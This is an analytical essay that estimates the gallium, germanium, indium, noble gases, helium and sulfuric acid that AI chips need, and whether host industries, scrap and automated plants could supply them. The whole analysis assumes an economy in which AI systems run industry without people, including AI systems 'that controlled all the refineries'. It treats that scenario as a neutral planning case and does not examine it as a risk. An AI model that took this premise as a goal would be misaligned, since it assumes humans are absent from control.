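The amount of these three metals needed depends more on the number of processors than on the number of silicon wafers. Epoch AI says manufacturers cut each advanced wafer into dozens of usable AI dies, the separate pieces that go into processors. At 60 dies per wafer, 400,000 to 688,000 wafers would yield 24 to 41 million dies.

A gallium nitride power transistor has a thin active layer on a silicon base. A layer 5 micrometres thick on a chip of 10 square millimetres contains about 0.26 mg of gallium. At the same 40% efficiency, the manufacturer would buy about 0.64 mg. Even if every die needed 100 of these transistors to convert its power, a year's supply would take only 1.5 to 2.6 tonnes of gallium.

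Lasers and detectors for optical links take even less metal. An indium phosphide chip 0.3 mm on each side contains about 0.1 mg of indium. If each die needs forty of these chips and half the material is lost, 24 million dies a year would take about 0.2 tonnes of indium.

Manufacturers also use indium alloys to carry heat away from chips, according to Argus Media. A pad 0.3 mm thick on an 8 square centimetre die would contain about 1.8 grams of indium, roughly 200 times as much as the lasers and detectors need. Putting one on all 41 million dies would take 74 tonnes of indium a year. This is probably well above present use, since semiconductors account for only about 10% of all indium use, by an estimate in the same article. An economy short of indium could switch to thermal grease and either let chips run hotter or cool them better, so this demand would be one of the easiest to avoid.

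Most of the germanium goes into the optical fibre, because the processors' transistors contain only traces. If fibre takes 40% of the 343 tonnes of germanium used in 2025 and manufacturers make 500 million kilometres of it a year, each kilometre needs about 0.27 grams. A kilometre of fibre for every AI die would then take 7 to 11 tonnes.

### Host feed for AI processors and for all chips

The table combines these needs with each material's host ratio. It assumes that plants lose a third of their hafnium, half their germanium and half the gallium that dissolves. The indium ratio is based on current recovery, and the krypton and helium figures do not account for losses.

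| Input | Chips | Annual need | Host feed required | Share of host industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium | AI | 1 kg to 5 t | 0.2 to 800 t of zircon | under 0.1% |
| | All | 0.35 to 40 t | 56 to 6,300 t of zircon | up to 0.5% |
| Neon | AI | 0.8 to 70 t | 0.05 to 4.5 billion m³ of air | up to 1.3% |
| | All | 230 to 540 t | 15 to 35 billion m³ of air | 4 to 10% |
| Krypton | AI | 250 to 9,400 m³ | 0.2 to 8.5 billion m³ of air | up to 2.5% |
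| | All | 74,000 m³ | 67 billion m³ of air | 20% |
| Helium | AI | 0.02 to 4 million m³ | 0.05 to 10 billion m³ of natural gas | up to 0.3% |
| | All | 6 to 32 million m³ | 16 to 80 billion m³ of natural gas | 0.4 to 2% |
| Sulfuric acid | AI | 2,400 to 940,000 t | 800 to 310,000 t of copper | up to 1.7% |
| | All | 0.7 to 7.4 million t | 0.2 to 2.5 million t of copper | 1 to 14% |
| Gallium | AI | 1.5 to 2.6 t | 88,000 to 150,000 t of bauxite | 0.03 to 0.05% |
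| | All | up to 900 t | up to 51 million t of bauxite | up to 17% |
| Germanium | AI | 7 to 11 t | 29,000 to 150,000 t of zinc | 0.2 to 1.2% |
| | All | up to 343 t | up to 4.6 million t of zinc | up to 35% |
| Indium | AI | 0.2 to 74 t | 2,400 to 890,000 t of zinc | up to 7% |
| | All | about 110 t | 1.3 million t of zinc | 10% |

The shares for neon and krypton are based on the air separated to supply oxygen to steelmakers' converters, roughly 340 billion cubic metres a year. This figure assumes that 1.3 billion tonnes of steel are made with 55 cubic metres of oxygen per tonne. Other industries separate air too, so the true shares are smaller.

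The helium rows assume natural gas with as little helium as Qatar's and a world gas output of about 4.1 trillion cubic metres. Nitrogen wells with 1% helium could supply the same amount of helium from a twenty-fifth as much gas. For sulfuric acid, the table uses copper smelting because smelting would supply the acid without oil or natural gas.

The same tonne of host material can sometimes supply two byproducts. Air contains both neon and krypton, so an economy needs to process only enough air for whichever requires more. Germanium and indium are both byproducts of zinc, but they tend to be most concentrated in different kinds of zinc deposit. An economy that needed both might have to run two sets of mines, and its total zinc production could approach the sum of the amounts required for each.

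The AI rows describe 2025, but AI chip production is growing much faster than the host industries. If AI chip production doubled every year while copper smelting stayed the same, the share of the smelters' acid it needs would rise from 1.7% to 100% in about six years.

### Byproducts that the hosts could still yield

The current ratios of host output to gallium, germanium and indium output reflect how much of these metals companies choose to recover. In *Quantifying the relative availability of high-tech by-product metals* (2017), Frenzel, Mikolajczak and colleagues estimated how much more companies could extract with the prices and technology of the time. They call this amount the supply potential.

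Frenzel's *An abundance of key elements* explains why multiplying a host's output by an average grade gives a wrong estimate of byproduct supply. Extraction is worthwhile only above a threshold concentration, and mines differ greatly in both grade and size, so a few large, rich mines can supply most of a byproduct while many others supply none. The calculation therefore has to be done mine by mine, but few companies publish the composition of their concentrates. To fill that gap, the paper assigns each geological type of mine a range of likely concentrations and runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

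They found that, from 2014 levels, gallium and germanium production could rise at least fivefold and indium production could double. Compound Semiconductor's *Gallium and germanium production could be seven times higher* gives a larger multiple for gallium and germanium, based on Frenzel's work.

Since then, producers have used up some of that spare supply. World gallium output was roughly 440 tonnes in 2014, so a fivefold increase would bring it to 2,200 tonnes. Output had reached 900 tonnes by 2025, and could still grow to about two and a half times that. For indium, Frenzel gives a minimum supply potential of 1,500 tonnes a year. Refineries made 1,100 tonnes in 2025, so on that minimum they could increase output by only about a third. Both estimates would be higher if updated for growth in bauxite and zinc mining since 2014.

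Frenzel blamed the unused potential mainly on a lack of extraction equipment at smelters. Managers preferred to spend money on their main product, and one large new circuit could flood such a small market. Losing one large buyer can also upset these markets, as when the price of indium fell after China's Fanya Metal Exchange collapsed in 2015. Equipment is less of an obstacle today. USGS estimates that the world has the capacity to make about 1,700 tonnes each of gallium and indium a year, well above the output of either.

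#### How higher prices would change supply

Higher prices would increase the supply of gallium most. Frenzel's supply curves show that they would make it worthwhile to treat more bauxite with a lower gallium content. The curves for germanium and indium from zinc are already close to vertical, so a higher price would add little unless miners also produced more zinc. The curves stop applying if the byproduct becomes as valuable as the main product, because companies would then open mines for it.

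An economy that ignored prices could recover more than the supply potential, which is an economic estimate, up to the physical limit. For gallium, that limit is about 10,500 tonnes a year, the amount that dissolves in alumina refineries. The gain would be smaller for germanium and indium, because the supply potential already includes most of what their ores can supply.

Frenzel and his colleagues estimated how far byproduct production could grow, but their estimates can also help show how far a host industry could shrink. Semiconductors take about 110 tonnes of indium a year, or 7% of the 1,500-tonne minimum. If plants recovered all the indium that Frenzel considers worth extracting, less than a tenth of today's host production would supply the semiconductors. The share could be even smaller if the mines that stayed open were the ones richest in indium.

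### Building the hosts small

A few plants could supply the amounts in the table's AI rows. One copper smelter like Kansanshi in Zambia makes more acid than AI chips would need at the highest estimate. A zinc smelter like Clarksville could supply about 12 tonnes of germanium a year if it processed ore as rich as Gordonsville's and recovered half the germanium in its residue. Supplying the krypton and neon would take at most 15 air separation plants of the size that serves a large chip factory. Canada already produces more helium than the highest estimate for AI chips.

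Only gallium would need a plant much smaller than usual. Processing 88,000 to 150,000 tonnes of bauxite would yield 44,000 to 75,000 tonnes of alumina, while the Wagerup refinery in Australia can make 2.9 million tonnes a year.

Refineries this small have worked before. In 1900, when the Bayer process was about a decade old, the world made less than 10,000 tonnes of aluminium, which takes less than 20,000 tonnes of alumina. Small scale would not slow the build-up of gallium in the liquor either, because that depends on how many times the liquor is recycled.

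#### What small plants cost

Engineers often estimate the cost of a smaller plant with the six-tenths rule:

cost of small plant = cost of large plant × (small capacity ÷ large capacity)^0.6

The rule roughly holds because a tank's capacity depends on its volume, while the amount of steel in it depends on its surface area. A refinery 1/66 to 1/39 the size of Wagerup would cost about 8 to 11% as much to build. Each tonne of capacity would cost four or five times as much, so a company selling alumina could not compete. But a buyer that wanted only two tonnes of gallium would avoid about nine-tenths of the construction.

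Smaller plants also use more energy per unit of output. A small digester has more surface for each litre of hot liquor, so it loses heat faster. The cold parts of a small air separation unit gain heat faster for the same reason. Extra insulation can make up for some of this.

The six-tenths rule is a rule of thumb and is less reliable over large changes in scale. Pumps, valves and instruments don't shrink in proportion, and some are already close to the smallest size manufacturers make. A small refinery also needs the same types of equipment as a big one, including digesters, filters, precipitation tanks and a boiler, plus a supply of caustic soda. Shrinking the hosts therefore saves a lot of material and energy but does little to reduce the variety of machines an AI economy would have to build and repair. The whole-host view is more accurate about that variety than about tonnage.

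#### One plant or several

An economy with a single zinc smelter would stop producing germanium whenever the smelter broke down. Gallium, germanium, indium and hafnium keep for years, so the economy could stockpile enough to cover repairs. A hafnium plant could run for a few weeks, fill a storeroom and shut down until the next production run. An alumina refinery is less suited to running intermittently because aluminium hydroxide crystallises in the pipes when the liquor stands and cools.

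Helium and sulfuric acid are harder to store, so their plants would need backups. By the six-tenths rule, two half-size smelters would cost about a third more to build than one full-size smelter, which may be a reasonable price for a supply that doesn't depend on one furnace.

#### What to do with the main product

At the scale of AI processors, most of the unwanted material would be manageable. The small alumina refinery would produce 67,000 to 115,000 tonnes of aluminium hydroxide a year, enough to cover a football pitch 8 to 13 metres deep. The hydroxide is stable and could be left in the open, though wind would spread the dust. The red mud would be more of a problem because it is caustic. The zinc, about 56,000 tonnes a year, would take up little space as ingots.

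Separating 5 tonnes of hafnium would leave about 340 tonnes of zirconium oxide, which would fit in a small warehouse. Air separation plants can release unused gases.

At today's total chip output, the quantities would be much harder to deal with. Recovering 900 tonnes of gallium a year at Wagerup's expected rate would leave about 39 million tonnes of aluminium hydroxide annually. Unless the helium came from nitrogen wells, it would come with up to 80 billion cubic metres of natural gas, which operators would have to burn or pump back underground.

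## Demand for the host products when there are no people

Many customers of the host industries are people, or companies that sell to people. Without people, there would be no demand for drink cans, home heating or fuel for family cars, but machines would still need cables, motors and steel frames. On the shared-host view, these uses would keep the refineries and smelters running. Demand for refining also depends on where the metal comes from, because an economy that melted down old cars and window frames could have plenty of aluminium without refining bauxite.

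### What machines would still use

Packaging took 24% of American aluminium in 2025, and consumer durables such as fridges took 8% (Merrill, 2026, *Aluminum*). A machine economy would drop both but keep the electrical uses (9%) and machinery (8%). Transport (36%) and building (13%) are harder to divide, since it would not need passenger cars or house windows but might still need lorries and factory walls. About 17% of demand would remain if it kept no transport or building uses, and 66% if it kept them all.

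The same method gives an estimate that 30 to 90% of copper demand would remain without people. Flanagan reports that American copper goes into buildings (42%), electrical and electronic products (23%), transport equipment (18%), consumer goods (10%) and industrial machinery (7%). Much of the copper in buildings and vehicles is wire. USGS's *Copper Statistics and Information* puts all electrical uses, including building wiring, at about three-quarters of copper use. Factories and data centres need wiring as much as houses do, so the remaining share would probably be well above 30%.

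The table lists these ranges next to the share of each host that chips need at today's total output. The other ranges are rough estimates, because the USGS sheets give no percentages for zinc or platinum.

| Host product | Uses that would go | Uses that machines would keep | Share of demand kept | Share needed for all chips made today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Cans, foil, household goods | Power lines, machinery | 17–66% | Up to 17% (gallium) |
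| Copper | Household goods, house wiring | Motors, cables, transformers | 30–90% | 1–14% (sulfuric acid) |
| Zinc | Car bodies, house roofs | Coatings on pylons and frames | 25–80% | Up to 35% (germanium) |
| Steel | Housing, cars, appliances | Factories, machinery, pylons | 20–85% | 20% of steelworks' air (krypton) |
| Natural gas | Home heating, fertiliser | Power stations, industrial heat | 0–75% | 0.4–2% (helium) |
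| Refined oil | Car fuel, holiday flights | Plastics, lubricants, some freight | 15–60% | 0.4–4% of oil and gas sulfur |
| Platinum | Car exhaust catalysts, jewellery | Chemical catalysts, glassmaking, electronics | About 30% | Unknown (ruthenium, iridium) |
| Nuclear-grade zirconium | None directly | Reactor fuel cladding | 0–100% | Up to 0.5% of zircon (hafnium) |

These shares apply to an economy that kept its machine uses at their present size. In Binder's models, a fully automated economy growing at full speed would make much more metal than people do now.

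#### Platinum and oil

Platinum and oil would probably lose the most demand. Carmakers have been the main buyers of platinum-group metals since 1979, according to USGS's *Platinum-Group Metals Statistics and Information*. They fit exhaust catalysts because the fumes harm people, so machines that still drove petrol lorries could leave the catalysts out. An AI economy might use hydrogen to store energy or make iron, which could restore some demand for these metals. Hydrogen technologies often use ruthenium alongside iridium and platinum, according to the platinum industry's association (IPA, 2026).

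Road vehicles burn almost half of the world's oil, and electric motors could replace most of their engines. Plastics and other petrochemicals take about a sixth, and chip factories need some of these, including photoresist. Even if oil were used only for petrochemicals, its sulfur could probably supply the chip factories. The pollution rules that make refineries remove sulfur would lapse, but an economy that needed sulfuric acid could keep the same equipment running.

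#### Natural gas

Power stations burn roughly two-fifths of the world's natural gas. A machine economy might keep them or replace them with solar panels, so the estimate of gas demand is very wide. Helium production could fall even if gas production didn't. Qatar produces helium cheaply because companies there liquefy natural gas for export. AI systems could instead build their data centres beside the gas field and burn the gas there, which would release the helium into the air unless they added a separation plant. This would not affect helium production from Canada's nitrogen wells.

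#### Zinc and steel

According to Tolcin, the leading use of American zinc is galvanising steel, mostly for cars and construction. Galvanising takes about half of the world's zinc. If machines galvanised half as much steel as people do and dropped every other use of zinc, about a quarter of zinc demand would remain. They could also protect steel with paint or plastic instead of zinc, or replace the steel with aluminium.

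Demand for steel matters less here because chip factories can get neon and krypton from their own air separation plants. Construction uses about half of the world's steel and machinery about a sixth, so demand without people would depend mainly on how much the machines build.

#### Zirconium

The chemical and nuclear industries are the leading consumers of zirconium metal, according to USGS (2025). UxC, a nuclear fuel consultancy, reports that nuclear power has been growing again over the past four or five years. An AI economy that ran on solar power would not need zirconium cladding for reactors, but it could still separate hafnium from a small amount of zircon.

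#### Whether enough would be left

In the low estimates, demand for aluminium would support just enough refining to supply all the gallium used today, and demand for zinc would be too low to supply all the germanium. But people now use many of the chips and most of the optical fibre made with these metals. Supplying gallium for AI processors took at most 0.05% of the world's bauxite in 2025. An alumina industry at 17% of its present size could still supply gallium for about 340 times as many processors as in 2025. A zinc industry at a quarter of its present size could supply germanium for about 20 times as many. It could supply indium for fewer than four times as many if every processor had an indium heat pad, but for over a thousand times as many if none did.

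These multiples assume the plants that stay open have recovery circuits. If AI chip production doubled every year, it would reach 20 times its 2025 level in a little over four years, and zinc smelting would have to grow too.

### What happens when copper and zinc demand falls

*How “black swan” disruptions impact minor metals* (Sprecher, Reemeyer and colleagues, 2017) models a smaller fall in demand. In its scenarios, graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, comes into wide use for carrying electricity and preventing corrosion, and replaces 25% of copper demand and 33% of zinc demand between 2025 and 2040. The paper compares the expected supply of five companion metals with demand, with and without this disruption.

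Sprecher sorts the five metals into three groups in a conference summary:

| Group | Metals | Effect of the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Cadmium | Slightly smaller surplus |
| Low volume | Germanium, indium | Modest shortage grows to 20–50% by 2050 |
| Profitable | Silver, molybdenum | Shortage of 10–20% |

Producers were discarding half of the available cadmium in 2014, so losing some zinc smelters would hardly harm its supply. Some mines could produce molybdenum by itself at a higher cost, and some zinc mines could become lead and silver mines. The supply of germanium and indium could adjust less easily. Sprecher says that enough other sources of both physically exist, but that prices would have to rise a great deal before anybody used them.

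This is good evidence that the supply of germanium and indium would suffer if zinc demand fell, but the size of the shortage would differ in an economy without people. The model is based on demand in a human economy, where semiconductors use only about a tenth of the indium, so a 50% shortage would leave plenty for chips if the machines made no screens. The machines could also use the expensive sources without waiting for prices to rise.

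According to Sprecher, indium has to build up in a zinc smelter's internal recycling streams before it is concentrated enough to recover, and only fully integrated plants with suitable ore have the volume and technology for this. A shrinking zinc industry might therefore still recover indium if it closed some plants, but might stop if it made every plant smaller.

#### Mines that sell several metals

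Which mines close matters as much as how many close. *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves*, a 2025 paper by John Ryter of USGS and colleagues including Nassar and Frenzel, models the production and prices of copper, cobalt and nickel together. An ordinary supply curve shows how much of one metal producers will sell at each price of that metal. But a mine that produces several metals earns money from all of them, so the amount of cobalt on the market also depends on the prices of copper and nickel. The curve therefore becomes a surface with an axis for each price. The accompanying dataset, *Historical and simulated global production, price, and demand* (Ryter, 2025), includes figures for 2001 to 2033.

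Copper provides 60% of cobalt and nickel provides 38%, according to Fastmarkets' *How global copper, nickel markets will drive the outlook for cobalt*, and copper ore usually yields about ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt. Suppose copper demand fell by a quarter. If all copper mines cut output equally, the world would lose 15% of its cobalt:

0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15

But if cobalt sells for three times as much per tonne as copper, it adds 30% to the revenue of a mine with that ratio. That mine could stay open at a copper price that forced a similar mine without cobalt to close, so the loss of cobalt would be smaller than 15%. Gallium adds less than 1% to an alumina refinery's revenue, so it would not protect the refinery in the same way. The refineries that survived a collapse in aluminium demand would be those with the lowest costs, and they might not have the most gallium. AI systems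 that controlled all the refineries could choose which ones to keep.

The original model treated demand for each metal as independent. *Modeling byproduct and coproduct mine production and mineral substitution* (Ryter, 2026) adds the effect of one metal's price on demand for another. When cobalt is expensive, for example, battery makers may switch to designs with more nickel. Ryter found that these effects were negligible when the cross-price elasticity was below 0.05, that is, when a 10% rise in one metal's price changes demand for the other by less than 0.5%. The elasticity between gallium and aluminium is probably well below that, since gallium doesn't substitute for aluminium in uses such as power lines. A forecaster could therefore estimate demand for the two separately, even though their supply is linked.

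### Metal that people left behind

Machines could meet their need for aluminium without mining bauxite. They would inherit the aluminium in every car, aircraft and office block, and could melt it down without an alumina refinery. If they did, refining would stop, and so would gallium recovery. This is the strongest objection to the shared-host view, and it applies even if machines use as much aluminium as people do.

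The United States already relies heavily on scrap for its aluminium. According to Merrill, it recovered about 3.6 million tonnes from scrap in 2025 and smelted only 660,000 tonnes of new metal. However, more than half of the scrap was factory waste, and the country also imported a lot of aluminium.

*Byproduct Metal Availability Constrained by Dynamics of Carrier Metal Cycle* (2016) estimates how much gallium could be available up to 2050 under different scenarios for the aluminium industry. There is plenty of gallium in the ground, so the limit in its model is how much new aluminium the world makes. New production depends on how much aluminium is in use, how long products last and how much of the metal people recycle.

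Product lifetimes would matter much less without people. A window frame now becomes scrap when somebody demolishes or renovates the building, perhaps after 50 years. If nobody lived there, robots could take the frame at once. They could also collect metal that recyclers now miss. Spiller, Göke and colleagues (2025) say in *Chasing the lost copper* that the copper industry has yet to capture much of its potential scrap.

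#### How long the scrap would last

About 1.3 billion of the roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of aluminium ever made may still be in use, which equals nearly 18 years of smelter output at the 2025 rate of 74 million tonnes a year. Flanagan's sheet puts total copper production up to 2015 at 600 million tonnes, and mines have added about 200 million since. If two-thirds of that copper is still in use, the amount in use equals about 23 years of mining.

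But a growing economy would use up this scrap metal quickly. The table shows how long 1.3 billion tonnes of aluminium would last, assuming that none is lost and that the machines recycle none of their own worn-out equipment. The middle row is close to the low estimate, in which demand is 17% of its present level.

| New aluminium needed in the first year | No growth | 10% growth a year | Doubling every year |
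|---|---|---|---|
| 74 million tonnes | 18 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| 13 million tonnes | 100 years | 25 years | 7 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 1,300 years | 51 years | 10 years |

An economy that doubled every year would exhaust the scrap in about a decade, even if it started very small. The reply is much weaker at 10% growth, which is very fast for a human economy, because the economy would then not need bauxite for decades.

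#### Gallium while the refineries are closed

An economy that lived on scrap for a few years could prepare by storing gallium. AI processors needed at most 2.6 tonnes in 2025. If that amount doubled every year, seven years of chips would take:

2.6 × (2⁷ − 1) ≈ 330 tonnes

Producers now make that much gallium in less than five months. Without a planned reserve, the machines would have much less to use. American consumers held only 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, according to Schnebele, and nobody in the United States recovers it from discarded devices.

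The scrap aluminium may also contain far more gallium than recyclers assume. AlCircle's *Gallium faces growing pressure as aluminium production shifts to recycling* gives less than 1 part per million for recycled aluminium, which looks much too low. Alumina from a refinery that doesn't recover gallium carries about 70 grams of it per tonne. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so the metal could contain up to 130 grams of gallium, and ordinary remelting would not remove it. At 100 grams per tonne, the aluminium now in use would hold about 130,000 tonnes of gallium.

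Recyclers don't recover this gallium, but one existing process could concentrate it. Makers of very pure aluminium pass a current through molten layers, and gallium stays behind in the copper-rich alloy at the bottom. Treating 26,000 tonnes of scrap a year this way could yield 2.6 tonnes of gallium if none were lost. The process would draw about 40 megawatts continuously, at about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne of aluminium. It would also produce high-purity aluminium that the economy could use.

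#### Scrap from the other hosts

Scrap would not delay the return of zinc smelting as long, because rain and air slowly corrode the zinc on galvanised steel and leave less to recycle. Furnaces that melt scrap steel collect zinc in their dust, but the smelters that first made this zinc had already removed its germanium and indium. An economy using scrap zinc would therefore have to get germanium or indium from old smelter waste, germanium-rich coal or a smelter run for its byproducts.

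Demand for platinum would fall at the same time as abandoned cars became a source of scrap. If a billion cars each contained 3 grams of platinum-group metals, the total would be 3,000 tonnes, more than eight years of the world's mined platinum and palladium. Exhaust catalysts use platinum, palladium and rhodium, so the scrap would provide almost no ruthenium or iridium. The machines might have to keep a platinum mine open for those two metals even though they already had more platinum than they could use.

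## Running the host plants without people

Machines running a zinc smelter or a platinum mine for an AI economy would have to do all the work people do there now. Computers already handle most routine control in the host plants, but people still find leaks, clean tanks, replace worn parts and rebuild furnaces. Some hosts need far more of this work than others.

### Air separation from a distant control room

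Air separation plants come closest to running by themselves. One control centre in France managed production at 22 plants when it opened, according to Air Liquide's *Digital transformation* (2017). The company opened a second centre in Malaysia for 18 plants in eight countries (Air Liquide, 2018). Linde has five such centres, and each of its air separation units has about 500 sensors, according to Linde Engineering's *Maximizing Plant Availability*.

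A remotely controlled plant may still have people on site. The industry's standard, the Asia Industrial Gases Association's *Unmanned Air Gas Plants* (2022), counts a plant as unmanned if it runs for any period without someone there who is qualified to deal with an emergency. A plant staffed only during the day would count.

The control system can start the plant, adjust its output to what customers need and shut it down safely, even if the link to the control centre fails. Restarting after a fault can require someone on site. AIGA forbids remote or automatic resetting of the emergency stop, because the instruments may not show everything that went wrong. After strong vibration in a machine, a safety fault in an oxygen compressor or any high-priority alarm, it also advises against a remote restart until someone has investigated on site. Rising pressure in the insulation around the cold equipment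 can mean a leak, so someone has to investigate immediately.

Safety instruments also need regular testing, because one that has failed may give no sign of it until an emergency. AIGA says companies usually specify them to fail dangerously no more than once in 11 to 1,100 years, depending on the grade. Across an economy's many plants, failures would be more frequent. If the 63 nitrogen plants that could have supplied chipmakers' neon in 2021 each had one instrument that failed once a century, one of the 63 would fail about every 19 months.

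Some of these rules would matter less without people. AIGA says a lone worker should not, for example, enter confined spaces, do high-voltage electrical work or work at height. Those limits protect the worker, so a robot might do the same jobs alone unless they took two pairs of hands. A robot with cameras and gas sensors could also do many of the investigations that AIGA wants before a restart. Truck drivers are often the most frequent visitors to an unmanned plant, but a plant that pipes nitrogen to a chip factory needs few of them.

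### How the other hosts compare

The table lists routine control separately from the work that brings people on site. It describes typical modern plants; many older ones are less automated.

| Host plant | Mostly automatic | What still needs people | Effect of a sudden stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air separation | Start-up, purity, output, shutdown | Leaks, compressor repairs, inspection | Columns warm up and take days to cool again |
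| Gas liquefaction | Compression, cooling, storage | Gas leaks, turbine overhauls, corrosion checks | Equipment warms up; operators may have to burn off gas |
| Alumina refinery | Temperatures, flows, chemical dosing | Scale, worn pumps, caustic leaks | Hydroxide settles and crystallises in tanks and pipes |
| Copper smelter | Furnace feed, oxygen, gas cleaning | Tapping, relining, boiler repairs | Molten metal and slag can freeze; linings can crack |
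| Zinc smelter | Roasting, leaching, often stripping zinc from electrodes | Cleaning cells, replacing electrodes, leaks | Deposited zinc starts to dissolve back into the acid |
| Open-pit mine | Driving trucks, some drilling | Breakdowns, tyres, explosives, roads | Little damage unless the pit floods |

Helium production might need fewer workers than the gas liquefaction row suggests. The Saskatchewan producers use adsorbers to separate helium from nitrogen, and AIGA's standard covers similar plants that make oxygen and nitrogen. Wells can also be controlled remotely. Operators run the seabed wells of Norway's Snøhvit gas field from a liquefaction plant about 140 kilometres away, although that plant has its own workforce.

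Lee gave a mine in Chile as an example of a site that is hard to automate. Gabriela Mistral, a Chilean copper mine, has used driverless trucks since it opened in 2008. A truck that runs day and night needs four or five drivers, so a fleet of 50 driverless trucks replaces at least 200 drivers. The mine still employs hundreds of people, and much of their work is maintenance.

At the other extreme, South Africa's platinum mines and their plants employ roughly 180,000 people and produced about 120 tonnes of platinum in 2025, or two-thirds of a kilogram per worker, along with palladium, rhodium and other metals. Many of the miners drill by hand in tunnels about a metre high, where the reef is too thin for large machines. A mine that processed 3 million tonnes of UG2 ore a year would yield about 6 tonnes of platinum before losses, so at that output per worker it would need around 9,000 workers.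 Mechanised mines need far fewer, but Lee's concern about labour is still strongest for ruthenium and iridium.

Alumina refining is between these extremes. The Kwinana refinery in Australia, with about 800 employees, could make roughly 2.2 million tonnes of alumina a year, or 2,750 tonnes per employee.

### Two months at a copper smelter

In 2025 the German copper company Aurubis stopped its smelter near Pirdop, in Bulgaria, for about two months of maintenance. It had been planning the shutdown since 2023. Around 2,000 people from 12 countries joined the plant's own staff and completed 120 projects for nearly €115 million, according to Aurubis' *Largest modernization at the Bulgarian site in 30 years successfully completed* (2025).

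The crews mainly renovated the flash furnace, which burns dry copper concentrate in oxygen-rich air and can process about 1.5 million tonnes of it a year. They replaced steel walls, cooling units and 15 kilometres of copper pipe, then lined the furnace with more than 1,500 tonnes of heat-resistant brick. If each brick weighed 10 kilograms, they laid about 150,000 of them. They also had to assemble a huge crane on site to lift two new dust filters, which together weighed 900 tonnes. In the acid plant they installed a new converter and six heat exchangers, together weighing over 1,000 tonnes.

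Averaged over time, this is less labour than it sounds. Aurubis now expects to wait three years between shutdowns at Pirdop instead of two:

2,000 people × 2 months ÷ 36 months ≈ 110 full-time jobs

On the old two-year cycle, the same shutdown would have averaged out to about 170 jobs. Aurubis attributes the longer interval to better equipment and automation. The estimate assumes that all 2,000 people stayed for the full two months, which they probably didn't, and this shutdown was unusually large.

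The plant needs its whole maintenance crew at once. Contractors deal with this by moving from site to site, and robots could do the same. A crew that spent two months at each smelter could serve up to 18 smelters in three years. But one smelter of about Pirdop's size could supply the acid for all AI chips. If an economy had only that smelter, the crew would work on it for two months and then have no smelter work for 34 months. General-purpose robots could build chip factories during that time, but robots that could only reline furnaces would stand idle.

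#### Work that nobody can plan

Aurubis also runs a smelter in Hamburg, which was shut for maintenance from 7 May to 11 July 2024 (Argus, *Germany's Aurubis copper smelter back from maintenance*, 2024). About 2,000 people, 1,500 of them from outside companies, carried out roughly 500 tasks (Aurubis, 2024). The previous shutdown, in 2022, took 56 days, 11 more than planned. Recycling Today attributes the delay to high winds, which held up the cranes, and to work that only became apparent once the plant had stopped.

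AI systems would have the same problem. They could plan the order of the jobs and have the parts ready, but sensors outside a furnace can't reveal every crack inside it, so the robots would have to handle damage that wasn't in the plan.

Lee makes a related point about tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that very capable systems could learn by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

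The Hamburg shutdowns offer some evidence for each of them. Aurubis (2022) called detailed knowledge of local conditions indispensable for outside workers. But it also acknowledges that these workers don't know the site completely and that the tasks are unique, and it admits them after several hours of safety training. Skilled newcomers can evidently do much of the work, at least when permanent staff direct them. A system that had to learn without such guidance would make more mistakes, which can be expensive in a smelter.

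### Robots that clean and repair plants

Robots already do some of the dirtiest jobs. In an alumina refinery, scale builds up on the walls of tanks and digesters. Workers traditionally put up scaffolding inside and broke the scale off with jackhammers. *Customized Descaling Robot Arms* (Harvey and Bergeron, 2019) describes remotely controlled arms that do this with water jets, hydraulic hammers or spinning chains. Harvey and Bergeron work for Mecfor, which makes the arms.

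Cleaning a large tank by hand took two to five workers four to six weeks. With the arm, it took one or two workers less than a week, so the labour fell from between 8 and 30 worker-weeks to less than two. Mecfor reports that its arms have cut the time lost to descaling by more than half in every case, but these are a vendor's figures.

A person still steers the arm from a cabin outside the tank, using cameras and sensors. Mecfor offers to automate the cleaning sequence, so that may be the easiest part to do without a person. Somebody also has to move the arm to the tank, lower it in or bolt it down, and take it out afterwards.

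The arms are also highly specialised. One of Mecfor's machines folds into eight sections to enter a digester through an opening about 21 centimetres square. Other tanks need a tripod or an arm with a 20-metre reach. A refinery could end up with several kinds of cleaning robot, each with its own spare parts. A humanoid robot could in principle use a jackhammer as people did, though it would probably be slower. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid, because most equipment is built for human workers, and designers to drop that constraint later. A refinery designed for robots could have larger openings, or arms built into its tanks.

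Similar machines work in oil refineries, which supply much of the world's sulfur. Duffy (2022) describes a robot that cleaned oil tanks at a British refinery while its operator followed the work on cameras and gas monitors from a protected control unit. Jansen, Sloley and Schroeder's *CAROL* presents a robot that removes used catalyst from refinery vessels. Because the robot doesn't need to breathe, it can work in spaces filled with inert gas, and fewer people have to enter them.

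Smelters are also automating furnace tapping. To tap a furnace, workers drill through a clay plug so that molten slag or metal can run out, then reseal the hole. During the 2024 shutdown, Aurubis installed a machine at Hamburg to drill and plug the slag hole. The company expected it to automate slag tapping and make it safer, but gave no figures for how much work it would save.

Four-legged robots already patrol some industrial plants, where they read gauges and look for overheating equipment. They can replace many of an operator's rounds, but they seldom repair what they find. Repairs, such as freeing a seized bolt or replacing a pump, are usually the least automated step and still need a person.

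### What happens when everyone leaves

On 28 March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit the industrial zone in Abu Dhabi where Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA) has a smelter and an alumina refinery. EGA evacuated everyone, and the whole site went into emergency shutdown. The evacuation is the closest recent example of host plants suddenly losing their workers, though the attack also damaged the site, which delayed the restart.

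The aluminium smelter fared worst. Its cells hold molten aluminium under molten salts at about 960°C, and the electric current that makes the metal also keeps it hot. When the current stopped, the aluminium froze in all 1,262 cells and left solid pads of up to 45 tonnes, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's EGA restores 50% of Al Taweelah smelter* (2026). Almost 80% of the cells could restart once crews had removed the metal. The others needed repairs or completely new linings.

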